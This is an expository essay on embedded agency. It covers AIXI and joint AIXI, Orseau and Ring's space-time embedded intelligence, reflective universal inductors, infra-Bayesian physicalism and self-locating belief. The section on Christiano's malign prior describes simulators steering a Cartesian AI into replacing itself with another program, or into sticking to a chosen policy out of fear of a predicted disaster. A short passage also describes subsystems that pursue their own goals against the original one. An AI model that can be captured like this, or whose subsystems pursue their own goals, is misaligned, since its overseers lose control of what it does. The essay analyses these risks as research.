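Suppose Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2 run the same program and have had the same experiences. Whatever one decides, the other will decide too. In the standard loop, Model 1 has a single output channel, and everything else, including Model 2, is part of the environment.

AIXI can partly cope with this. One of its hypotheses is a program in which the other robot's move always matches AIXI's, and it might come to believe that hypothesis after enough rounds. But it would have to learn the match as a regularity, like the link between the heater and the temperature. It couldn't infer the match from being told that the other robot runs AIXI, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI.

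The loop also leaves out what goes on inside an agent. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible. An embedded agent that wants to save the world might set up a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might then pursue money even when that undermines the original goal. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, when an agent searches a large space of possible programs and picks one that does its own optimizing. The AIXI formula can't describe this failure, because it treats the whole calculation as a single step.

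AIXI also doesn't have to worry about its future self, because the formula stipulates that its later choices will maximize the same sum of rewards. For Emmy, her future self is another part of the environment. Keeping her goals over time is much the same problem as building a successor that shares them.

### Predicting your own actions

The most direct fix is to stop treating the agent's actions as inputs that need no explanation. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, an agent that does this. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail. More broadly, Wyeth (2025) wrote when announcing the paper that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and hadn't found one.

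Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is a probability distribution over such sequences, with prior weight $w_i$. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, its weight becomes

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

Joint AIXI uses these weights to predict the next percept, then plans as AIXI does. Because $\nu_i(ha)$ includes the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the agent's own actions, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting those actions as well as percepts, whereas in AIXI it gains weight only by predicting percepts.

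This could cause trouble in an environment where each percept is a single bit that copies the action. Under hypothesis A, percepts always copy actions but actions are coin flips, so each cycle has a probability of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Hypothesis B assigns the correct action a probability of 0.9, but it also assigns a 20% chance to the sequence stopping before the next percept, so each cycle has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. B therefore gains weight relative to A, although it predicts percepts less well.

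A third hypothesis, with B's predictions about actions and A's rule for percepts, would predict better than either. But joint AIXI considers only distributions that a program can approximate from below, by a series of rising estimates. When we split such a distribution into its predictions about actions and its predictions about percepts, the pieces may lose that property. So the third hypothesis may not be among those joint AIXI considers.

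Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that joint AIXI can fail in this environment. For some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will copy the action, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts, given the actions, falls to zero. For ordinary AIXI, which has the copying rule among its hypotheses, the corresponding probability stays above some fixed positive number.

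They also have a positive result for a version of joint AIXI whose predictions are rescaled at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1. This version eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions are, provided the percepts never stop. Together, the two results show that the missing probability in the copying example must have been on the sequence ending rather than on the wrong bit, because rescaling fixes the problem. If we interpret the shortfall as Martin and colleagues do, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die.

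The negative result makes the strong assumption that an adversary chooses the actions, and the sequence that causes the failure is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own behavior isn't among its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about its actions. But a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. It is still unknown whether it would behave well in reasonable environments, or whether rescaling helps when the environment involves chance. The result is a good reason to doubt joint AIXI, but it doesn't show that it fails in use.

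This repair removes the assumption that actions come from outside the laws that produce the percepts. It still assumes that the channels are fixed and that the agent has more computing power than any world it can imagine.

Another variant, reflective AIXI, deals with that imbalance. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the device. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. An agent with such an oracle can have hypotheses that include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach and note that a program whose guesses eventually settle can approximate some reflective oracles. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agent would evaluate a chance to improve itself.

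### Letting the environment run the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes much further, in two steps. In the first, the environment shares the agent's memory. The agent's current program outputs a proposed next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually run, which may be the proposed one, a damaged copy or something else. The environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory, so the theory no longer needs separate channels. But a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's code.

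If the environment can read the agent's code, no agent is best in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

In the second step, the environment also runs the agent. The agent is then just some of the bits in the environment's memory, and it gets only as much computation as the environment provides. Orseau and Ring write $\pi_t$ for the contents of the agent's part of memory at time $t$, and define the value of a history of contents as

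$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is everything before time $t$ and $\pi_{1:t}$ is everything up to and including it. The distribution $\rho$ says how the world is likely to evolve. The utility function $u$ gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the importance of time $t$. The best agent is

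$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long.

AIXI's formula has a "max" at every future step, while this one maximizes only once, over the program that goes into the world at the start, and then sums over what might physically happen. Only whoever writes that first program makes a real choice, subject to the length limit. To apply the formula, someone must also supply $\rho$, $u$ and the weights $\gamma_t$.

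Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent begins as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose that program A does nothing and its heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step. Program B builds a shield, which lowers the chance to 80% in the first step and raises it to 99% afterward. If only the first three steps count, and count equally, A has a value of about 0.81 and B about 0.79. If the first ten steps count, A's value is about 0.59 and B's is about 0.76. The person comparing the programs supplies the utility function and the horizon, and neither program has to represent them.

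This approach removes nearly everything the split assumes. The agent has no private memory and no guaranteed channels, and the environment can destroy it. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, or mix with its surroundings until there is no clear boundary. Orseau and Ring point out that $\pi_t$ then represents whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which could be the whole world.

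There is still a boundary at the first moment, around the initial $\tilde l$ bits, and still a designer who stands outside and compares possible worlds. Demski and Garrabrant object to the designer because an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to decide how it should think. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment too, but their formula doesn't model them. Wyeth and Hutter object instead that the theory assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. This seems right as far as guidance goes, since the formula defines the best program but not how such a program would learn or plan. Orseau and Ring also note that embedding hides the loop and makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions.

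### Agents that predict a universe

Meulemans and colleagues keep the loop and use a single distribution over actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does. They then look for a set of hypotheses that the agent itself can belong to.

Each hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$, which gives a probability to every history. The agent's part of the universe is $\lambda(a\mid h)$, the chance of each action after history $h$, and the environment's part is $\lambda(e\mid ha)$. The agent's beliefs form a weighted average of universes,

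$$\rho = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda$$

and it updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as after each percept. The average also has two parts. One is a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$, which predicts what the agent will do, and the other is an environment model $\rho(e\mid ha)$.

To choose a policy, the agent keeps the environment model and replaces the self-model with a candidate policy $\pi$. The *embedded best response* is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward after this replacement. The calculation requires $\rho$ to give every action nonzero probability after every history, because otherwise the agent would have to condition on an event of probability zero.

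A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how such an agent can differ from an ordinary one. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks the other player is probably similar to itself, and gives these probabilities to four simplified universes:

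| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 45% | 5% |
| **Agent defects** | 5% | 45% |

Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Given that it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1, so defecting is worth $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$. The embedded best response is therefore to cooperate. An ordinary agent would not treat its own action as evidence about the other player. It would assign a 50% chance to the other player cooperating whatever it did itself, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of evidence is a good reason to act.

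The difference comes entirely from the connection between the agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about everything else. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection by

$$S(\lambda) = \log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\nu$ are the policy and the environment that make up $\lambda$. For the universe in which both players cooperate, this is $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85 bits. If $S$ is zero for every universe, they prove, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. So predicting one's own actions isn't enough to make a difference. An earlier agent called Self-AIXI also predicts itself, but it keeps one set of beliefs about its policy and a separate set about its environment, so its own actions tell it nothing about the world. A simplicity prior over universes, by contrast, always produces some connection, because a universe with two similar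 agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

The central result about prediction requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that for some constant $C>0$, the agent's beliefs give every history at least $C$ times its true probability. Then, with probability 1, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions about its own actions and about other agents that are predicting it.

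This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and what the agent does depends on its prior. Suppose two agents are learning about each other, and the second has no hypothesis that matches the first. Adding one changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its policy, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include the new policy. Adding that policy may change the first agent, and so on. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

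Meulemans and colleagues build such sets in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is a predictor that can consistently reason about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor, and they prove that one exists. They also show that when agents with a grain of truth play a repeated game, their behavior approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Such an equilibrium can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, each player treats the others' policies as fixed, so both defect.

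This repair stops separating the agent's beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world, and it lets the true universe be one of the hypotheses. But it still keeps the channels fixed, and it avoids the size argument only by using idealized predictors with unlimited computing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

The embedded best response also mishandles damage to the agent. Suppose the thermostat has a button that rewires it to output "off" forever, and the agent's universes correctly predict this. That prediction about its later actions is part of the self-model, which the best response replaces with a policy of its own choosing. So the agent plans as if it could still switch the heater on after pressing the button. Meulemans and colleagues also define an agent that looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for everything after that. This agent would expect to output "off" from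 then on, and would count the cold room against pressing the button.

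## Why should a description of the world privilege no observer?

AIXI makes mistakes about itself because its hypotheses leave the agent out. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and her co-author Alexander Appel argued that such hypotheses also distort an agent's picture of everything else, from the laws of physics to the history of life. This five-step argument is their motivation for infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy later explained the argument in plainer terms to the podcast host Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

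1. The laws of physics single out no observer. They describe fields and particles everywhere, and they mention no eye, camera or thermostat.
2. A Cartesian hypothesis has to predict what one particular agent will observe, given its actions. The laws of physics don't do this by themselves. They need a *bridge rule*, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and its actions into physical changes.
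3. A bridge rule takes many bits to write down, probably more than the laws themselves.
4. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. So the true account of the world, with its bridge rule attached, starts with very little weight.
5. People adopt a simplicity prior because they expect the world to follow simple laws. A Cartesian agent applies the prior to laws plus a bridge rule, which is not a simple thing. Kosoy thinks this alone should make us suspect that something has gone wrong.

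For the thermostat, a bridge rule must derive the reading "19" from a list of every particle's position and velocity. To do this, it must specify which particles make up the sensor, average their energy of motion, convert the result to degrees and round it. To translate the action "on" back into a description of particles, it must specify which electrons in which wire start to move.

The rule needs many bits just to locate the sensor. Picking out one of $n$ places takes at least $\log_2 n$ bits on average, which *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information* describes as the absolute minimum. As a rough estimate, it takes 37 bits to choose one galaxy out of a hundred billion, 37 more to choose a star, and 3 to choose one of eight planets. Choosing a cubic centimeter within ten kilometers of the Earth's surface takes another 82 bits, and choosing one second in the history of the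 universe takes 59. The total is about 220 bits, not counting the description of how a sensor works.

The agent also has nothing to help it guess which object it is. A rule for extracting observations from a clump of dust in outer space is about as long as one for extracting them from a robot's camera, so the agent starts by treating the two as roughly equally plausible.

Step 4 needs a qualification, though. Rival theories of physics all need bridge rules, and if the rules are equally long, their lengths cancel when the theories are compared. For example, adding 220 bits to both Newton's theory and Einstein's doesn't change which one an agent favors. The penalty matters when the true hypothesis competes with one that can use a shorter bridge rule, or when the agent has to find the rule by trial and error.

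### How much do the extra bits slow learning?

Critics can reply that a predictor with a camera should learn a bridge rule of a few hundred bits, or even ten thousand, very quickly. By Solomonoff's theorem, a bridge rule of 10,000 bits adds only about 3,500 to the bound on the predictor's total squared error over an infinite sequence, and a camera with a million pixels produces a million values in every frame. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a similar result, that the number of wrong predictions on a deterministic computable sequence of bits is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

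Kosoy and Appel answer that learning to act can be much harder than learning to predict. For example, suppose an agent gets a reward for entering the right password of $n$ binary digits and can try again after each wrong guess. Predicting the result of a guess is easy, since almost every guess fails. Finding the password is much harder. Stating it takes only $n$ bits, but each wrong guess rules out just one possibility, so the learning time grows as $2^n$. At one guess per second, a 20-digit password takes about six days on average, and a 40-digit password takes about 17,000 years.

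Long hypotheses also take more computing time to find. AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computing time, so it can consider every program, but a real learner has to run the hypotheses it tests, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates.

Kosoy and Appel's complaint about slow learning is their least convincing. The password game proves that learning time can grow exponentially with description length, but not that bridge rules are like passwords. A robot that moves its arm slightly and checks its camera learns something from almost every movement, even when its current guess about the arm is wrong. Kosoy and Appel also had no proof, when they published, that an agent built on their own theory would learn faster.

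A bound on total error does not show that an agent will soon learn the rule. It limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them or how serious each one is. Once the agent has discarded the hypotheses that predict badly, those that remain may differ only in rare situations. The data that would distinguish them can be slow to arrive, and until then their relative weight depends mainly on the prior.

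### A towel over the camera

Suppose a robot has learned the laws of physics and its own bridge rule. Then, for the first time, someone throws a towel over its camera and every pixel goes black. What should the robot expect to happen next?

The ordinary hypothesis is that physics carries on as before. An exotic hypothesis is that physics stays the same until all the pixels go black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. Both hypotheses fit everything the robot has seen, so only the prior can separate them. The exotic hypothesis is longer, by an amount that depends on the terms used to describe the pixels going black. The bit counts below are invented for illustration.

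| How the exotic hypothesis describes the event | Extra bits | Prior odds of exotic to ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| "All pixels are black" | 20 | about 1 to a million |
| "No light reaches the sensor of the camera at this place, built in this way" | 400 | about 1 to $10^{120}$ |

The odds are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-400}$. A Cartesian hypothesis can use the short description because its bridge rule already defines the pixels. The laws of physics contain no pixels, so writing the exception into them requires first locating the camera, which takes at least 220 bits by the estimate above, and then describing what a camera is.

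Odds of one to a million are harmless for a single hypothesis, but the constant could change in many ways, and Filan points out that the new value might even be a simpler number than the old one. If a thousand exotic hypotheses each need 20 extra bits, their combined odds are about one to a thousand. At 400 bits each, their combined odds are only one to $10^{117}$.

The towel is just one such event. The screen might also turn completely white, or show exactly the same image a hundred times in a row. When nothing strange follows such an event, the agent can discard the hypotheses that predicted it would, but each new event has its own exotic hypotheses that the agent hasn't tested.

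A black screen is a good reason to be uncertain about the camera, because the power may have failed or the lens may be broken. Ordinary physics already allows for both possibilities. The Cartesian agent is also uncertain whether electromagnetism itself depends on what its camera shows.

### Existence as evidence

The theory of evolution explains how people who could think of it came to exist. Kosoy and Appel count this in the theory's favor. People who accept the theory partly for this reason can then use it to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

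Evolution is a *theory of origin*, which explains how, within a physical hypothesis, the agent comes to exist and so to affect the world. To see what such a theory might add, suppose a robot is comparing two physical theories that have equal prior weight and make the same predictions about everything the robot observes once it is running. The chance that the world ever produces such a robot is 1 in 10 under the first theory and 1 in 1,000 under the second. If the robot counted its existence as evidence, it would favor the first theory by 100 to 1.

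A Cartesian robot would leave the odds even, because none of its hypotheses assigns a probability to an agent existing. The robot can't update on an event that its hypotheses don't describe.

Kosoy goes further and says that such agents cannot reason about their origins at all, because whatever happened before their first observation is undefined for them. This seems too strong for AIXI. One of its programs could simulate four billion years of evolution before producing its first percept, and that might be the shortest way to predict the fossils and hospital records the agent later sees. The agent could also get some indirect evidence from bridge rules, because no short rule will extract camera images from a world where nobody has built a camera. But it still lacks a direct way to give a theory credit for making its existence likely.

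Philosophers disagree about how much credit that should be, especially when a theory predicts many copies of the same thinker. This is part of the problem of self-locating belief, which the next section covers.

### Simulators with a shorter bridge rule

The most alarming consequence comes from an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, summarized in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He argues that many of the programs in Solomonoff's prior contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the prior and succeed. Very short laws, such as those of Conway's Game of Life, can describe a whole universe, so some short programs may well contain intelligent beings.

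In Kosoy's version, the inhabitants of another universe want to influence ours. They expect someone here to build a powerful Cartesian AI, so they simulate what it would observe. They record the results in an easily specified physical quantity in their own universe, comparable to the spin of an electron.

The AI now has two explanations for what it sees. In the ordinary one, it is a machine on Earth, and the hypothesis needs a long bridge rule to find its camera and turn physical fields into pixels. In the other, it is in a simulation, and the hypothesis needs only the laws of the simulators' universe and a short rule for reading the record. The simulators have already chosen this AI and rendered its pixels, and because their actions follow from the laws of their universe, specifying those actions adds no bits to the hypothesis.

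If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, it starts with $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight. The advantage would shrink if the simulators had many targets. If their records held a billion AIs, the bridge rule would need about 30 bits to pick one out, but the remaining 70 bits would still give the hypothesis about $10^{21}$ times the weight.

The simulators keep their simulation accurate until a moment they choose. The simulation then predicts that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a certain other program, and something terrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself. The prediction is false, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the AI no longer exists to learn from this.

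Solomonoff's theorem provides some protection, because a hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts worse than its rivals. With enough data, no simulator can keep control of a predictor in a computable world. But the hypothesis loses weight only after a mistake, and here a single mistake would be enough to do the harm. The protection is weaker still for an agent that acts. Filan describes a variant in which the simulators predict disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. If the predicted disaster is bad enough, the AI never departs from the policy and so never finds out that the prediction was false.

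The story also requires the AI to work out a lot about beings in another universe, including what they want, and it isn't obvious that any real system would do this. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* points out that Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation of running on a computer, even though anything that draws conclusions about our universe is part of that universe. The author considers this a mistake in the prior that makes the attack more credible, but still has many reservations about whether the attack works.

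Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but that does little to answer the malign prior argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* also points out that a version limited to programs of a certain length and running time can be computed and has similar guarantees about its errors. It is less clear whether simulators could exploit the limited version, since simulating an intelligent civilization takes a great deal of running time.

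Kosoy and Appel say that without the complexity penalty for a bridge rule, the simulation hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, though they don't claim that their theory makes such attacks impossible. An AI could then protect itself by requiring several leading hypotheses to agree before it did anything drastic. That safeguard would be useless if one false hypothesis had $10^{30}$ times the weight of the true one.

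### Could a Cartesian agent discover physicalism?

Solomonoff's prior contains every computable way of assigning probabilities to observations. If it is better to reason from a description with no privileged observer, then some program should predict observations by reasoning that way. AIXI would consider this program along with all the others and eventually rely on it. So perhaps nobody needs to build such a description into AIXI.

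Kosoy and Appel reply that the program would be very long. A physicalist agent works out what it should observe by looking for places in the world where its own source code is running, so a Cartesian hypothesis that encodes this reasoning has to include the source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so its hypothesis would be infinitely long.

A computable agent has finite source code, but on the measure Kosoy and Appel use, an agent's intelligence cannot exceed its Kolmogorov complexity, so a highly intelligent agent must have a long program. If the program is a million bits long, physicalism starts with a weight of roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

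They found that translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist gives little prior weight to the view that the world divides into an agent and an environment. Each kind of agent therefore starts out nearly certain that the other's view is wrong, and universality can't determine which view an agent ought to start from.

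A Cartesian agent might take a long time to gather the million bits of evidence it needs to change its mind, even if its camera records that many bits in a second. An observation counts as evidence only if the two views make different predictions about it, and their predictions are the same for almost everything a camera normally sees. They differ in situations such as the first towel or the simulators' chosen moment, and the agent might have to go through many of those before it had enough evidence.

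Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own source code, so that mentioning the code adds almost nothing to the length. The two views would then be roughly equivalent, at least for an agent that cares only about its own observations.

Kosoy has since softened the claim. She told Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own if they had a computer to experiment on. The computer might be able to run a short version of the agent's source code, and a hypothesis could then refer to that code without becoming much more complex. In her toy example, AIXI has access to a computer that can solve the halting problem, that is, tell whether any program will ever stop, and AIXI is a short program on that computer. Kosoy says she is still somewhat confused about this, but that it would reduce some of the problems. She argues that people would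 still need the physicalist theory to understand what such an agent had come to believe.

This concession weakens the case for building agents differently, but not the theoretical complaint, because an agent that arrives at physicalism still does so despite its prior.

### Physics, priors and rationality

Only step 1 is a claim about physics, and it has a good historical record. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) describes how the supposed center of the world has shifted. A young child is at the center of its own world, with coordinates (0, 0, 0). Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the center, and Copernicus put the Sun there. Later astronomers found that the Sun is one star among billions. Each change improved the account of the world but also reopened a question that had a trivial answer under the older view, such as why we live on this planet and not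 another.

Quantum mechanics makes step 1 less secure, because measurement plays a special role in its textbook form. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of observers, lists several puzzles about observers, including theorems that challenge the idea of observer-independent facts. Kosoy and Appel set aside theories in which consciousness affects physical events. Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched, though not fully proved, a way to describe quantum mechanics in their framework without a special observer. Hutter says that his concern with the observer's location is unrelated to quantum measurement.

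Step 2 follows from the definition of a Cartesian hypothesis, while steps 3 and 4 depend on the prior. A designer could make the bridge rule short by choosing a universal machine with a built-in instruction meaning "the pixels of this camera". But this would privilege the observer by hand and require the designer to know in advance where the camera would be.

Step 5, and the complaints about the towel and evolution, also depend on a view about rationality. Someone who thinks a theory is only a summary of their own observations could accept all of these supposed problems. For them, a black screen really is a simple event, and a theory gets no credit for explaining how the observer came to exist. Kosoy's examples are persuasive to people who believe the world existed before they did and doesn't depend on what they see. The simulation argument relies less on this view, because an AI that replaced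 itself due to a false prediction would have made a mistake by its own standards.

Hutter accepts that physics singles out no observer and still thinks a theory must pay for the observer's location. He calls an objective theory of everything incomplete until someone adds an "observer localization", which says how to find the observer's experience in the universe that the theory describes. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarizes his rule as a sum to minimize:

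$$\text{length}(\text{theory of everything}) + \text{length}(\text{observer localization})$$

His reason is that without the second term, the best theory would be absurd. A very short program can write out the counting numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on forever), and its output contains every finite string of bits. If a finite string can record the entire history of our universe, the output contains that record too. If only the length of the theory mattered, this program would be a better theory of our universe than the laws of physics.

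But nobody can use this theory to make predictions without knowing where in the sequence to look, and specifying that place takes as many bits as the record itself. For example, the string 1011 is the eleventh number in the list, and writing "eleven" in binary takes the same four bits. Hutter concludes that without the record, such a theory is closer to a theory of nothing. Under his rule, the theory ranks below ordinary physics because specifying the location takes so many bits.

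This is a serious challenge to any theory that leaves out bridge rules, because the bits that Kosoy and Appel object to are the ones that rule out the counting theory. They need another way to rule that theory out. Their agent uses an operation called the bridge transform to find which programs a hypothetical world runs, including the agent's own. If everything happens in that world, the agent's choice doesn't change what happens, so the world usually has little effect on its decisions. The agent can therefore ignore the counting theory when it acts, although it hasn't found any evidence against it.

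## Can a description with no privileged observer say what I will see?

Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman, destroys her and builds ten exact copies. One copy wakes in a red room and the other nine in green rooms. Before opening her eyes, each copy knows the whole arrangement, down to the position of every atom in every room, but she can still wonder what color she will see.

More physics won't help her work out which of the ten copies she is, because the description already lists all ten women and what each will see. If someone added the note "you are copy 4", all ten would read it and nine would be misled.

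In philosophy, a *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is. The copies' predicament raises a serious objection to descriptions that privilege no observer, because even if such a description were complete and correct, people might not be able to work out from it what to expect.

Most uncertainty about one's own position is less puzzling, because a full physical description would resolve it. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is doesn't know how long a particular body slept. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty. The copies have *pure* self-locating uncertainty, which remains even when they know all the physical facts. This requires their experiences to be identical, because if one copy hears a noise that the others don't, she can find herself in the description by looking for the woman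 who heard it.

### Third-person physics and first-person predictions

The physicist James Hartle distinguished a *third-person description*, which covers what the universe contains and how it changes, from a *first-person description*, which covers what we observe of it. Thomas (2015), in *Who's looking at you?*, quotes him on this distinction: "Experience is first person, physics is third person!"

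*The Observer Strikes Back* (Hartle and Hertog, 2015) treats observers as physical systems like any others, with no special role in the laws. But observers matter when we predict our own observations, because what is most likely to occur may not be what we are most likely to see.

Their simplest model treats the universe as a collection of boxes, each standing for a region as large as the part of the universe we can see. Suppose there are two possible histories. With probability 10%, the universe has 1,000 boxes, all red. With probability 90%, it has 10 boxes, all blue. Each box has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an observer. If $p_k$ is the probability of history $k$, $N_k$ its number of boxes and $p_E$ the chance of an observer in each box, the probability that we see the color of history $k$ is proportional to

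$$p_k\,\bigl[1-(1-p_E)^{N_k}\bigr]$$

The bracket is the chance that the history contains at least one observer. When observers are rare, it is roughly $p_E N_k$, so red's weight is proportional to $0.1 \times 1000 = 100$ and blue's to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The probability of seeing red is then 100/109, or about 92%, although the blue history is nine times as likely to occur. If observers were common in both histories, both brackets would be close to 1 and the probability of seeing red would fall to about 10%.

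This calculation only conditions a third-person theory on the fact that someone is there to look. It works because all the boxes in a history have the same color. When copies of us could see different things, the theory needs something extra.

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, call the extra ingredient the *xerographic distribution*. They imagine that our data, meaning everything we know about the world and ourselves, occurs at $N$ different places. The number $\xi_A$ is the probability that we are the copy at place $A$. The probability that we will observe $q$ is then

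$$P^{(1p)}(q) = \sum_A \xi_A\,P(q \text{ at } A)$$

For the ten women, $P(\text{red at } A)$ is 1 in one room and 0 in the other nine, so the sum is the weight that $\xi$ gives to the red room. A uniform distribution gives 10%, and a distribution that puts half its weight on the red room gives 50%. Srednicki and Hartle point out that even a deterministic theory with exact starting data doesn't determine $\xi$. $\xi$ is a separate assumption, and observations test the theory and $\xi$ together.

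They don't insist that $\xi$ be uniform, partly because of *Boltzmann brains*. In some cosmological models, the universe lasts forever and random fluctuations occasionally assemble a brain with exactly our memories. Such brains would vastly outnumber ordinary people. With a uniform $\xi$, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and our next observation will probably be disordered. If $\xi$ favors copies near the Big Bang, we get normal predictions that we can check. Hartle told Thomas that our still being here in a few minutes would be some evidence against the uniform distribution.

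Testing $\xi$ this way is less informative than it sounds. If a copy sees red, the distribution that put all its weight on the red room predicted that best, and any other outcome would likewise favor the distribution that put all its weight on it. Srednicki and Hartle note a mild version of this problem, where assuming that we are typical only of observers who share our data trivially explains that data better. So which $\xi$ we favor depends mostly on the prior over $\xi$.

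Hutter's rule, which adds the bits needed to locate the observer to a theory's length, could supply a prior, but it wouldn't obviously give the uniform answer. "The red room" is a shorter description than "the seventh green room". If one bit specifies the color and about three more specify which green room, the red copy gets half the total weight. In a language that simply numbered the rooms, that copy would get about a tenth.

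### What should a copy bet?

Many philosophers would say that each copy should expect red with probability 10%. Adam Elga's principle of indifference gives equal credence to all positions within a world that feel the same from the inside. Nick Bostrom uses bets to argue for a similar rule. If all ten copies bet on green, nine of them win.

Adlam replies that this argument assumes a goal. Suppose each copy can buy a ticket that pays her $1 if her room is red. The copies reason identically, so they all accept or refuse at the same price. If they care equally about everyone's winnings, they should pay at most 10 cents, because the ten tickets together pay out $1. If they care nine times as much about a dollar for the red copy as about a dollar for any green copy, they should pay up to 50 cents. In general, if $c_i$ is how much they care about copy $i$, they should bet as if the probability of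 being copy $i$ were

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

On this account, the probabilities only encode what the copies care about, which rationality doesn't determine. Someone might reasonably ignore the winnings of Boltzmann brains, for example, since the brains would vanish before they could spend them.

In an ordinary bet, a gambler who wants to make as much money as possible still has to find out how often the coin lands heads, whereas the copies have nothing left to find out. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help, because to keep score for one observer we would have to track her from run to run. She could then locate herself by her history, and her uncertainty would no longer be pure.

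Aiming at true beliefs instead of money doesn't settle what to expect either. Expecting green gives nine copies a true belief and one copy a false one, but this is a reason to expect green only if we have already decided to count the copies equally.

If a thousand copies wake in a thousand green rooms, each should be certain of seeing green. But if one room is repainted red, Adlam's view has the uncomfortable consequence that a copy may rationally be almost certain of seeing red. She replies that the original certainty can rest on a third-person fact, that nobody with these experiences wakes in a red room. Repainting the room makes that false, so certainty of seeing green in the first case needn't become near certainty of it in the second. Her reply is consistent, but it doesn't make expecting red seem any more sensible.

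Adlam's account is more persuasive about choice. A copy can decide what to pay for the ticket without knowing which copy she is. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which Adlam cites, derives decisions from how much an agent cares about each of the people she might be. The agent can assign these weights to people described in the third person, such as "the woman in the red room". Physics doesn't determine the weights, just as it doesn't determine anyone's other preferences.

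### Can one's position be evidence about the world?

Now suppose the copies don't know the layout. Under one theory there are one red room and nine green ones, under another there are nine red rooms and one green one, and the two theories start out equally likely. A copy opens her eyes and sees red. With a uniform $\xi$, this favors the theory with nine red rooms by 9 to 1. But if she may use only the third-person fact that at least one copy sees red, the odds stay even, because that fact is certain under both theories.

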